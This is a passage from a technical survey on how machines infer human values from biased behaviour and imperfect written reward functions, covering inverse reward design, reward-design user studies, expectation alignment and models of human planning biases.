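Replacing the maximum with a softer choice models a Boltzmann-rational person. Changing the transition function T models someone who is too optimistic or misjudges how much control she has. Changing the discount factor γ models someone short-sighted, and changing the reward function R models someone who feels losses more than gains. The experiment simulated such people in 20 small random environments and had a learner with the correct model infer which of 64 reward functions each person had.

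With 30 observed moves, the learner learned more under at least one setting of every bias, except the distorted sense of gains and losses, than it did from perfectly rational behaviour. Strong optimism helped most, followed by a tendency to treat all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, and then by Boltzmann noise. Chan and colleagues picked the best of many settings for each bias, and plenty of the others made inference worse, so the result doesn't show that irrationality is usually informative.

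Their driving simulation shows the reason most clearly. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whether or not she cares much about speed. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges if she doesn't care much about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake if she does. After watching the far-sighted driver, the learner did no better than guessing among the four possible reward functions, equivalent to giving the right one a probability of 25%. After watching the short-sighted driver, the equivalent figure was 50%.

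The more a person's behaviour varies with what she wants, the more it reveals about her values. Chan and colleagues measure this as the mutual information between reward and policy, the amount by which seeing the policy reduces uncertainty about the reward. They prove that, in the same task, it can be zero for a rational person and as high as possible for an irrational one. A rational person can make the same choices however much she cares, as Alice did with her daily espresso.

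Alice's way of simplifying tasks can have the same effect. Suppose a learner knows that reaching the fast-food restaurant is worth 1 to her, and is trying to infer whether reaching the bakery is worth 2 or 4. A perfectly rational Alice goes to the bakery in both cases, so her choice doesn't help the learner tell them apart. Now suppose that keeping the door in mind takes mental effort, which subtracts 1 from the value of using it. If the bakery is worth 2, she ignores the door, as before. If it is worth 4, the expected value of heading there is 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, compared with 0.9 for fast food, so she uses the door. A learner that knows about the mental effort can therefore tell 2 from 4 after a single walk. But if the learner doesn't know about it and sees her take the street, it concludes that the bakery is worth less to her than fast food.

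Chan and colleagues found that when the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality and the person had some other bias, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. The quality of the inferences varied between biases even when the learner had the right model, but using the wrong model made them worse by much more than that. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is beyond her planning horizon. A Boltzmann learner infers that the two rewards are about equally good.

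A rough model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even a learner that confused two types of short-sightedness, a steep discount and a fixed horizon, did better than one that assumed no short-sightedness. The people were all simulated, but the result suggests that Skalse and Abate's worst cases, in which even a tiny error in γ can make the inferred reward badly wrong, are rare among ordinary reward functions.

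### When a better human model is worth its cost

Suppose a machine has to bring coffee to 100 people after seeing each of them leave the corner once. Eighty prefer the bakery and 20 prefer fast food. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume nobody makes random mistakes. The machine can follow one of three rules.

| Number of bakery lovers who missed the door | Wrong coffees if it ignores behaviour and always brings bakery coffee | Wrong coffees if it assumes that everyone saw the door | Wrong coffees if it allows for the right number who missed it |
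|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |

If only eight people missed the door, the better human model doesn't help, because most of the people who took the street do prefer fast food and the machine should bring it to them either way. If 40 missed it, the standard learner does twice as badly as a machine that learned nothing, and the better model prevents 20 mistakes. Its estimate of how many people missed the door can be poor, because any estimate above 20 leads to the same decision. This is one reason why knowing the type of an error can matter much more than knowing its exact strength.

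A better human model is therefore worth building when a shared misunderstanding leads many people to usually choose a worse action, and when the mistaken interpretation of their behaviour is plausible enough for the machine to act on it. Random slips don't justify the extra work, because the Boltzmann model already accounts for them if there are enough data. The extra work is most justified when the machine will use the inferred reward in a new setting, where copying people's choices isn't enough.

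If a better model is impractical and a misunderstanding may be widespread, the machine can give less weight to behaviour and more to its prior. In the table, this also cuts the errors from 40 to 20. Neither approach gets below 20, because one walk isn't enough to distinguish the 40 people who missed the door from the 20 who like fast food.

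## Inverse reward design when the designer misunderstands the task

A person can also tell a machine what she wants by writing a reward function. The machine still needs to infer what she wants, because people often write reward functions that don't match their goals. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written function, which it calls the proxy reward, as evidence about the one the designer intends.

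In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so the reward she writes doesn't cover lava. A robot that takes this reward literally may later drive into lava. One that uses inverse reward design (IRD) infers only that the reward leads to behavior she likes on dirt and grass, and stays unsure about lava.

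### How a written reward becomes evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a path by a list of features φ, such as how many grass squares it crosses, and a reward function by a list of weights w, one for each feature. The reward for a path is w · φ. The designer has true weights w in mind but writes proxy weights w̃. She expects the robot to work in a world M̃, and φ̃ stands for the average features of the paths it would take there if it pursued w̃. The probability that she writes w̃ is then

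P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with proxy rewards in place of actions and the true reward that each proxy earns in M̃ in place of an action's value. By Bayes' rule, the robot's probability for each candidate w is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

If M̃ contains no lava, no proxy would make the robot cross any, so the lava feature is zero in every term. The weight on lava therefore doesn't affect the likelihood, and the robot's beliefs about that weight don't change.

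Z(w) adds up exp(β w · φ̃) over every proxy the designer could have written. Without it, adding 100 points to every path would make a candidate look far more probable, although the candidate would still rank the paths the same way. But Z(w) is hard to compute. Each proxy in the sum has its own φ̃, so the robot must solve a planning problem for each one, and there may be infinitely many. Z(w) also differs between candidates, so it doesn't cancel when the robot compares them.

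Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the sum over proxies in two ways. The first samples a limited number of proxies, plans for each, and adds their terms to one for the candidate itself. The second replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all possible paths, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The robot works out how it would behave in M̃ under the proxy, then treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. This second form of IRD therefore shares IRL's vulnerability to a wrong assumption about the dynamics.

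Inverse reward design (IRD) can be compared to the way people interpret remarks. If someone tells you that some of the apples are red, you infer that not all of them are, because otherwise they would have said "all". A missing penalty can be informative in the same way, but only if the designer had a reason to consider writing one.

### Lavaland

If the robot maximises expected reward, its uncertainty has no effect on its choices. For example, if it thinks the weight on lava is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, it will treat lava as neutral ground because the average is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible weights and have the robot choose the path that does best under the worst weights in the sample.

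This rule worked much better when the robot picked the worst weights separately for each step than when it picked one set for the whole path, probably because a single set would have to be the worst for every type of terrain at once. The robot also needs something to compare rewards with, since the zero point of a feature is arbitrary. The best comparison was with the average features of its behaviour in training, which makes the robot fall back on that behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this worked because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

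They tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. They measured how often the robot entered lava under four conditions:

- The robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava, but the training map gave no information about the weight on lava.
- The robot had two sensors that agreed in training. In the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
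- The robot saw only 50 numbers for each square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares.
- The robot saw the same numbers, but a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the designer rewarded the labels.

A robot using IRD with worst-case planning entered lava much less often than one that treated the proxy reward as the true reward. It avoided lava reliably when it had a feature for each terrain, and did about as well with the raw numbers. The classifier made the task much harder for every method because it sometimes labelled lava as the target before any reward was applied.

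A simulated designer, not a person, wrote the rewards in this experiment. She understood the training map perfectly and only failed to foresee what the robot would meet later. Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a related method that trains a policy against the set of proxies that remain sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

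### What the designer has to know

IRD allows the designer to forget lava, but it still assumes that she knows a good deal.

| What the designer has to know | Where the assumption enters | What can happen if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot can do, and what follows | M̃ | She writes no penalty for something she thinks is impossible |
| How the robot turns a reward into behaviour | φ̃, which depends on the robot's planning | She rewards progress towards a goal, and the robot repeats that step forever |
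| Which other rewards she could have written | Z(w) | The robot takes an oversight for a decision |
| How good each outcome would be | w · φ̃ | She picks a proxy that leads to something she won't like |

The parameter β allows for mistakes in all of these, but only random ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest including systematic errors in later models.

### An illustration with a table

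The following numbers are invented. A robot has to carry something across a room, and it can either cross a table or go round it. Going round is worth 9 to the designer. Crossing is worth 10 if it is harmless and 5 if it scratches the table, and the robot starts with even odds on the two. The designer believes the robot can't cross the table, so she writes no penalty for doing so. The only other proxy she could have written has a penalty large enough to send the robot round. β is 1.

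Suppose the robot assumes that she knew it could cross. It then reasons that it would cross without the penalty and go round with it. If crossing is harmless, the probability that she leaves out the penalty is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + e⁹), or 73.1%. If crossing is harmful, the probability is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁹), or 1.8%.

| What the robot assumes the designer believed | Chance of no penalty if crossing is harmless | Chance of no penalty if crossing is harmful | Robot's probability that crossing is harmless |
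|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can cross | 73.1% | 1.8% | 97.6% |
| The robot can't cross | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At 97.6%, crossing has an expected value of 9.88, so the robot crosses. In the second row, both proxies lead the robot round the table in the world the designer imagined. Her choice between them therefore gives the robot no information, and its probability stays at 50%. Crossing then has an expected value of only 7.5, so the robot goes round.

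Worst-case planning can't reliably make up for a wrong model of the designer's beliefs. If the robot is 97.6% sure that crossing is harmless and draws ten samples from its beliefs, there is a 78% chance that none of them treats crossing as harmful. A larger sample would help, but if the robot trusts the designer more and sets β to 5, the probability it assigns to harm falls to about two in a billion, and no sample of realistic size would include that possibility.

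The formal definition of IRD already allows the repair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define M̃ as the world where the designer believes the robot will be deployed, so M̃ can include her false belief about the table. In Lavaland they use the actual training map as M̃, which matches the designer's belief only if she understands the map. The robot should therefore use her believed dynamics T̃ to interpret the reward and the true dynamics T to plan, as the joint learner did with Alice's construal.

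The robot has to find out what she believes, perhaps by learning her believed dynamics from her behaviour, but it doesn't need to be certain. With these numbers, it will go round the table as long as it assigns at least a 31% probability that she thought it couldn't cross.

The designer could also have found her mistake by testing the robot in a room with a table. The failure can therefore happen only if she wrote the reward without such a test, or if her tests never gave the robot a reason to cross.

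### How people write rewards

Most designers do test their reward functions. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience to earn as much reward as it can, and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then watched 30 experts, mostly PhD students, design rewards for a small game.

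In the game, an agent moves around a grid of 16 or 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can't eat while thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants had to assign a reward to each of four conditions: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry, and 0 otherwise, would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it.

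Nearly all of the experts (97%) wrote a more complicated reward function. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the final reward functions were valid, meaning that the best policy under them was also best for the real aim. Only 47% were still valid with the food and water in opposite corners.

The most common cause was that experts misunderstood what a reward does. Most of them (83%) set the numbers by judging how good each condition was relative to the others. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hunger alone, −0.35 for thirst alone, and 1 for neither. These numbers rank the conditions sensibly, but a reinforcement learning agent adds up its rewards over time, and it could get the highest total by standing at the water and drinking forever. Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate.

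Booth and colleagues see their results as support for IRD, since the experts' rewards were not perfect specifications. The results also count against IRD's model of the designer. A robot using IRD would work out that the reward function above leads to endless drinking in the harder layout, and take this as evidence that the designer likes endless drinking. Her mistake was about the robot's planning, not the room, but it would mislead the robot in the same way as the mistake about the table. Most of the experts shared the habit, so the mistake isn't the random error that β describes. Booth and colleagues suggest extending IRD to account for such systematic errors.

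The experts also changed their rewards for reasons unrelated to what they wanted. Twenty-two of them tried several reward functions and ended with one that was valid in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried another that worked much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one participant's early attempt scored 138,092 and the final choice scored 1,031. A designer may pick numbers because they help one algorithm learn, and IRD would wrongly infer preferences from them.

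The study covers one small game in which the researchers told everyone the true aim. Real designers may be unsure what they want, but they usually have more than an hour to work on it.

Better tools can expose the misunderstanding. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) score a reward function by how well its ranking of whole paths agrees with a person's, from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Because the function ranks paths by their accumulated reward, one that favours endless drinking scores badly if the person ranks that path low. In a study of 11 practitioners choosing rewards for the same game, those shown the score picked a working function 41% more often. Designers' habits seem harder to change. In a later study of the same measure, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 people tuning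 rewards for the game Lunar Lander still rewarded many intermediate steps instead of just the result.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) guides non-experts from a description of the task to its basic objectives and then to things a machine can measure. It then fits the weights to the person's preferences, so people don't have to put a number on each state. *RDA* (2026) defines the problem as having a system write the whole reward from a person's instruction, and it scores the reward by whether the resulting behaviour matches that instruction. But someone who thinks the robot can't cross the table is no more likely to mention the table in an instruction than to write a penalty for it.

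### Collecting more than one reward

Even a designer who understands the task can leave gaps in the reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who designs a program to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight from a training list. The program never favours an overnight flight on that list, and she forgets to penalise them. IRD can detect that the training list doesn't settle how much she minds overnight flights, but it can't determine how much she does.

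In their method, she chooses between a few reward functions at a time. The method selects the question expected to reveal most about her true reward, then updates its probability estimates with the IRD formula after each answer. For example, she might compare two reward functions that both ignore stopovers, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but her choice shows how she weighs price against sleep. Ordinary IRD learns only which reward function is best in training, while repeated comparisons can also reveal how all the others rank.

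With simulated designers, small questions chosen at random led to better decisions in new situations than ordinary IRD after as few as five answers. Well-chosen questions did better still. The method can't learn about a feature, such as lava, that is missing from the training environment.

Whether such questions correct a misunderstanding depends on how the designer answers them. Suppose the robot asks the woman who thinks it can't cross the table to choose between a reward with a penalty for crossing and one without. If she looks at each reward's paths, she will see the robot on the table and discover her mistake. If she reads only the weights, she will expect the same behaviour from both and have no basis for choosing. A robot that assumes she knows it can cross will then become 97.6% sure that crossing is harmless if she picks the reward without the penalty, or 78.5% sure that it is harmful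 if she picks the one with it. Mindermann and colleagues intend their questions to be answerable from the paths, which is a good reason to show them.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment. This saves her from fixing the robot's behaviour in one room only to spoil it in another. The robot treats each reward as evidence about a single true reward and multiplies the likelihoods:

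P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, M̃ₙ)

They tested this with 30 people designing rewards for gridworlds and 60 people designing rewards for a robot arm that had to keep away from a vase and a person. Designing a separate reward for each environment took people 51.4% less time on average than designing one reward for all of them, and the results had 69.8% less regret in new environments. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained some of the relevant features but not all of them. The participants were ordinary online workers, so the method seems easy to use. But the researchers showed participants the path to aim for and let them watch what their rewards produced, so participants had little chance to misunderstand what the robot could do.

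Multiplying the likelihoods also treats the designer's errors as independent, which is how Alice's repeated walks misled the standard learner. If the designer writes rewards for five rooms with tables and believes each time that the robot can't cross, the inferred odds that crossing is harmless are about 41 to 1 after one room and about 110 million to 1 after five.

### From the reward to what the person expected

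Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, build the person's misunderstanding into the problem. In their example, a woman asks a robot for tea and expects it to use the good leaves, but the quickest way to make tea is with poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. She also gives it a plan: fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb.

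The robot can still learn from the plan if it knows what she believes. It simulates the plan in her model of the world and looks at the final state. What she really wants must include what she asked for, and can't include anything missing from that state. Her goal might therefore include the good leaves, and also having used the ladder. The robot then looks for a plan that achieves as much of the final state as it can. If it can't achieve everything, it asks her about particular facts, such as whether she would mind tea without water. Asking whether she is sure she wants only tea wouldn't help, because she can't imagine tea without water and wouldn't think to mention it.

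Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on 25 standard planning problems, using human models made by randomly deleting rules from the true model. In 13 of the problems, the robot didn't need to ask any questions because it could achieve everything the person expected. In a set of block-stacking problems, it had to ask about nearly everything.

They extended the idea from goals to rewards in *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024). In this framework, a person starts with expectations about which states the robot will visit and how often, and writes a reward that she thinks will fulfil them. An expectation consists of a set of states, a relation such as "equal to" or "greater than", and a number. "Never enter the puddle", for instance, means that the robot's visits to the puddle equal 0. The framework then defines three terms:

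- A reward is human-sufficient if every policy that the person thinks the robot might choose fulfils all her expectations in her own model of the world.
- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the robot's model breaks an expectation there.
- A policy is expectation-aligned if it fulfils all her expectations in the robot's model.

A reward with no penalty for crossing the table is human-sufficient, because the designer thinks the robot will go around the table anyway. If crossing is harmful, the reward is also misspecified.

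### Is there a true reward at all?

Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that sometimes no reward is both human-sufficient and correctly specified. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, after which it can't act again. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has mixed up which is which. Any reward that she thinks will lead the robot to the safe state will therefore lead it to the unsafe one. They conclude that a single true reward for both models may not exist, and that this rules out methods such as IRD.

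The example works if the designer rewards pressing the switches. If she thinks the left switch is safe, she must give it the higher reward, and the robot will press it and end up in the unsafe state. But if she gives a reward of 1 for reaching the safe state, the robot will reach it by pressing the right switch, even though she expects it to press the left one. This reward works in both her model and the true one, and it describes what she wants better than a reward for pressing a switch.

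The theorem is therefore correct for rewards that attach only to actions, which may be all a designer has if the robot can't detect whether a state is safe. It doesn't rule out IRD for other kinds of reward. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's experiments, rewards attach to states, and the designer wants the robot to reach a goal and avoid certain states. A reward for the goal with a large enough penalty on every forbidden state would work in both models, provided the task is possible in both. But other rewards look just as good to her, including ones that leave out penalties for states she thinks the robot can't reach. IRD can represent this ambiguity if M̃ is the world she believes in.

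### Asking which expectations matter

Their algorithm works backwards from the reward to recover the person's expectations. It assumes the robot knows her model and that she expects the robot to act optimally. She can want the robot to avoid a state only if no optimal policy in her model visits it, because otherwise she would have written a different reward. She can want the robot to visit a state only if every optimal policy in her model visits it. The robot can therefore list the states she might want it to avoid and those she might want it to visit, testing each with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

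The robot then looks for a policy in the real world that avoids every state on the first list and visits every state on the second. If there isn't one, another linear program finds the smallest set of violations, and the robot asks about the states involved, with questions such as "do I need to avoid this state?" It updates the lists and tries again. The published constraint for states to visit is always satisfied, because it only requires a quantity that is never negative to be at least zero, so a working version needs a small positive threshold.

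In the table example, no optimal policy in the designer's model crosses the table, so the table goes on the list of states to avoid. The robot can go round it, so it does, without asking. If something blocked the way round, the robot would have to ask, and the designer would learn from the question that the robot can cross the table.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of gridworld, with human models that contained mistakes about obstacles, doors, puddles or a moving walkway. The results for the largest grid of each kind were:

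| Task | Average number of questions | Average time in seconds | Average number of expectations that simplified IRD broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway, 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles, 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms, 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle, 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze, 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The new algorithm is meant never to choose a policy that breaks an expectation. An older method that also asks questions failed to solve any of the problems within 30 minutes. The new algorithm asked few questions compared to the number of states, although 14 is a lot for a person to answer about one short walk.

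The comparison with IRD is less informative. Mechergui and Sreedharan left out the probability distribution over rewards, which is the central part of IRD. Their version gave a high reward to every state on the list to visit and a negative reward to every state on the list to avoid, then planned once. It couldn't ask questions, while the new algorithm could ask as many as it needed and always received true answers. Both lists came from the person's model, which the researchers supplied. The experiment shows that asking helps when the lists conflict, but not that expectations are a better target than rewards or that the method would work if the robot were wrong about what the person believes.

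*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the last assumption by giving the robot a set of models the person might have. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to a museum. She doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre. She may want to see both, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks every route passes them. The robot finds the places that are unavoidable in each possible model, tries to include them all, and asks about any it can't combine. To plan such a route, it must track which places it has already visited, so ten possible stops multiply the number of states by 1,024.

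The table would need only two models, one in which the robot can cross and one in which it can't. In the second, the robot has to go round, so it would do so without asking. This caution loses the designer one point if crossing is harmless, the difference between 10 and 9, and saves her four if crossing is harmful.

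## Inferring a person's understanding together with their values

Tulli and colleagues gave their robot a short list of ways the tourist might picture the city. Without such a list, a learner has to infer both what a person understands and what she wants from the same behaviour. Behaviour alone can't separate the two, so researchers have to supply part of the answer. The four methods below range from one whose designers supply nearly everything, including the person's reward, to one that learns from data how people plan.

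### What a driver notices when her goals are known

If a driver heads straight for a patch of ice, and we know she doesn't want to crash, she probably hasn't noticed it. Banerjee and colleagues build a learner that reasons this way, and call the problem it solves attention-aware inverse planning. They start from value-guided construal, the theory that people plan with the simplified version of a task that best balances reward against mental effort, and add habits of attention. Someone used to driving in North Dakota may look out for ice by default, while someone from southern California may overlook it even when it matters.

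In their model, a driver picks a construal C at the start of a trip. Here C is the set of objects she keeps in mind, and its probability is

P(C | s, λ) ∝ exp( value of representation + Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(C) )

As before, the value of representation is the reward that the resulting plan earns, minus one for each object in the construal C. φᵢ(C) counts the objects of type i in C, and λᵢ is the driver's bias towards noticing that type. Suppose that keeping a patch of ice in mind would save her 5 points, or 4 after subtracting one for the effort. She notices the ice 98% of the time if she has no bias, but only on about one trip in 400 if her λ for ice is −10.

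The learner can't see which construal she picked, so it adds up the probability of her driving ζ over all of them and looks for the biases that make the total as large as possible:

P(ζ | λ) = Σ_C P(C | s₁, λ) Πₜ π_C(aₜ | sₜ)

Banerjee and colleagues first tested this on a small grid. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, hitting a parked car lost 100, and hitting a traffic cone lost 10. Driving on ice carried no direct penalty, but the car slipped sideways 40% of the time. They simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50 for each type of object, and gave the learner 125 trips by each driver, five in each of 25 layouts. It recovered the biases about ice and cones well but was less accurate about parked cars, because a bias towards ignoring an object with such a large penalty has less effect on how someone drives.

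A standard IRL learner might compensate for ignoring attention by inferring an odd reward, such as a liking for ice. Banerjee and colleagues tested this in one layout, with a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice. They gave the learner the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, add another for ice between two cones, and adjust the discount rate and two kinds of random error. After 100 trips, its best imitation still drove differently. The simulated driver used two icy gaps between cones about equally often, while the imitation used the first, largely avoided the second, and sometimes missed the goal. This is probably because a driver who likes ice still knows it is slippery and plans for a slip, whereas the simulated driver planned as though the road were dry.

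The comparison doesn't rule out a reward that fits the driving. Banerjee and colleagues looked for a layout that would expose the problem. A learner that can reward every action separately can also fit almost any driving, just as the greedy explanation fitted Alice's trips for coffee.

They then moved to ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, and a pre-trained driving program controlled the car being studied. To simulate inattention, the researchers hid all but one of the other vehicles from the program. The biases concerned how the other vehicles were moving, for instance whether they were on course to hit the driver. The learner reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 trips each, or about 12 minutes of driving, and its accuracy levelled off at around that number of trips.

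Banerjee and colleagues used real scenes but simulated the driving with the same model that the learner inverted, so the learner's assumptions were bound to be right. The learner was also given the reward, and each simulated driver noticed one vehicle at the start and no others after that. If a driver could notice any combination of 15 vehicles, the learner would have to consider 32,768 construals instead of 15. The experiments show that this kind of inference is feasible, but they can't show that real drivers have these biases or that the method would reveal what a driver wants.

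### An unknown reward and a list of likely mistakes

Evans and colleagues leave the reward unknown but specify in advance which mistakes a person can make. She may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open, and she may give too much weight to rewards that come soon. They model the second mistake with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, she will take the $100 instead. The usual discount γ can't produce this reversal, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each extra day of waiting.

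In an example with invented numbers, a vegetarian café is worth 14 to a woman, a donut shop is worth 6, and k is 1. The donut shop is three moves away, and the café is two moves beyond it. At the start, the café's discounted value is 14/6 ≈ 2.3 and the donut shop's is 6/4 = 1.5, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the shop's value is 6 and the café's is 14/3 ≈ 4.7, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call such a person naive, because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. A sophisticated person foresees it and may take a longer route that avoids the shop. If the detour puts the café seven moves away, its discounted value at the start is 14/8 ≈ 1.8, which is still more than the donut shop's.

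The learner has to infer the value of each restaurant, the person's beliefs, her impatience, how much random error she makes, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or neither. Evans and colleagues start with uniform priors over a limited range of values, divide each range into steps, and apply Bayes' rule to every combination. They write the person's decision process as a short program in a language that runs the inference automatically. They can therefore add another bias by changing the program, without deriving a new method.

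In their main example, someone eats at a donut shop in two episodes and at the café in a third, after taking a longer route. A learner that assumes consistent preferences over time infers that this person prefers donuts and treats the detour as a random error. Evans and colleagues' learner can explain the detour as a way to avoid temptation, and gives a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 that the person prefers the café. This favors the café only slightly, despite more visits to the donut shop, but the preference inferred is stronger if the learner starts by assuming that large random errors are less likely.

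The walker was fictional and had no real preferences to check the learner's inferences against, so Evans and colleagues compared them with human judgments. In one study, they told 120 people that the walker knew all about the restaurants and had gone to the café twice before. The participants then rated four explanations for a new trip. They rated giving in to temptation highest when the walker ended up with donuts, and avoiding temptation highest when the walker took the long route.

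In another study, 71 people each saw one trip and wrote their own explanations, without being told what the walker liked or knew. Some suggested that he passed a nearer donut shop because he didn't know about it, or that he took the long route to reach a noodle shop and found it closed. Explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences were more common than those based on temptation, and the learner's three leading explanations for each trip matched the judges'. The study fills a gap left by Rane and colleagues' maze experiment, whose instructions told people that a walker might miss something, by showing that people think of misunderstandings without a prompt.

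A final group of 50 people saw all three episodes, and 54% of them inferred that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the learner's 0.59, but with their margin of error of 7 points, the result is also consistent with an even split. The result does suggest that people weren't just counting visits. The comparison also means little unless the judges shared the learner's model of temptation. Evans and colleagues accept that human judgment can't remain the only standard for testing such methods.

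### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known goal

Suppose a learner knows that Alice has an appointment with a dentist on the far side of a building. If she walks around the building when she could have cut through, she probably thinks it is locked. The learner can take this belief into account the next time she goes out for coffee.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turn this idea into a method with two stages. They assume that a person who acts badly in the real world may be planning almost perfectly for the world as she believes it to be. In the first stage, the learner watches her do tasks with known rewards and looks for believed dynamics T̃ that make sense of her actions. For each task i, the values that guide her must satisfy

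Qᵢ(s, a) = Σₛ′ T̃(s′ | s, a) [ Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′) ], where Vᵢ(s) = log Σₐ exp Qᵢ(s, a)

Each task has its own reward and values, but all tasks share one T̃. The learner adjusts T̃ and the values together to make the observed actions as likely as possible under the Boltzmann formula, with a penalty wherever the two sides of the equation differ. In the second stage, it uses the learned T̃ in place of the true dynamics to infer rewards in new tasks.

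One training task isn't enough. If the learner has only seen Alice go to the dentist, it can explain any walk by supposing that she thinks every step leads straight there. Trips to several known destinations rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain them all. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T̃ so that the person expects each action to do what some action really does, as when someone mixes up the buttons on a remote control.

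In one simulation, a person with this problem moved around a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. She might press "left" and move down. The learner's estimate of her beliefs improved with more training tasks. Inferring them was much easier when she mixed up the buttons the same way on every square than when the mix-up varied from square to square. In another simulation, the person had to steer an object that kept drifting after each push, but she believed it would stop. The learner correctly inferred that she ignored inertia, a mistake psychologists have also found in people's intuitions about moving objects.

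Reddy and colleagues then tested whether the inferred beliefs helped to infer values. When the simulated person was wrong about what her buttons did, IRL learned accurate rewards using the dynamics she believed in, but failed to learn what she wanted using the true dynamics. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. This gives some support for inferring what a person understands before inferring what she wants. But this order works only because the learner already knows what she wants in the training tasks.

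To test the method on people, Reddy and colleagues had 12 participants play Lunar Lander, each with and without help for 45 games. The game had nine possible landing sites, and the learner used games with known sites to infer the physics that players seemed to expect. Players steered as though gravity were weaker than it was, and a slower version of the game best explained their actions. The assistance program worked out where a player expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would come closest to producing that result under the game's actual physics.

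With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. However, the study tested only whether inferred beliefs can help people steer, not whether they improve estimates of what people want. It also can't establish that the players misunderstood the physics, because someone who understood it perfectly but reacted slowly might play the same way. Such a player would also benefit from a slower craft, and the assistance reduced average speed by 30%. The learner also considered a small set of possible beliefs, sampling 100 combinations of seven physical settings. Reddy and colleagues expect that larger models of belief would need better ways to exclude wrong answers.

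### Learning how a person plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to infer a person's reward function without any list of the mistakes she might make. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Once the network plans as the person does, the learner can hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function until the network's policy matches hers.

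An unrestricted planner could explain any behaviour with any reward, so Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They then try two further assumptions:

- The learner knows the reward in some tasks. The network trains on 7,000 policies with known rewards, and the learner then infers the rewards behind another 1,000.
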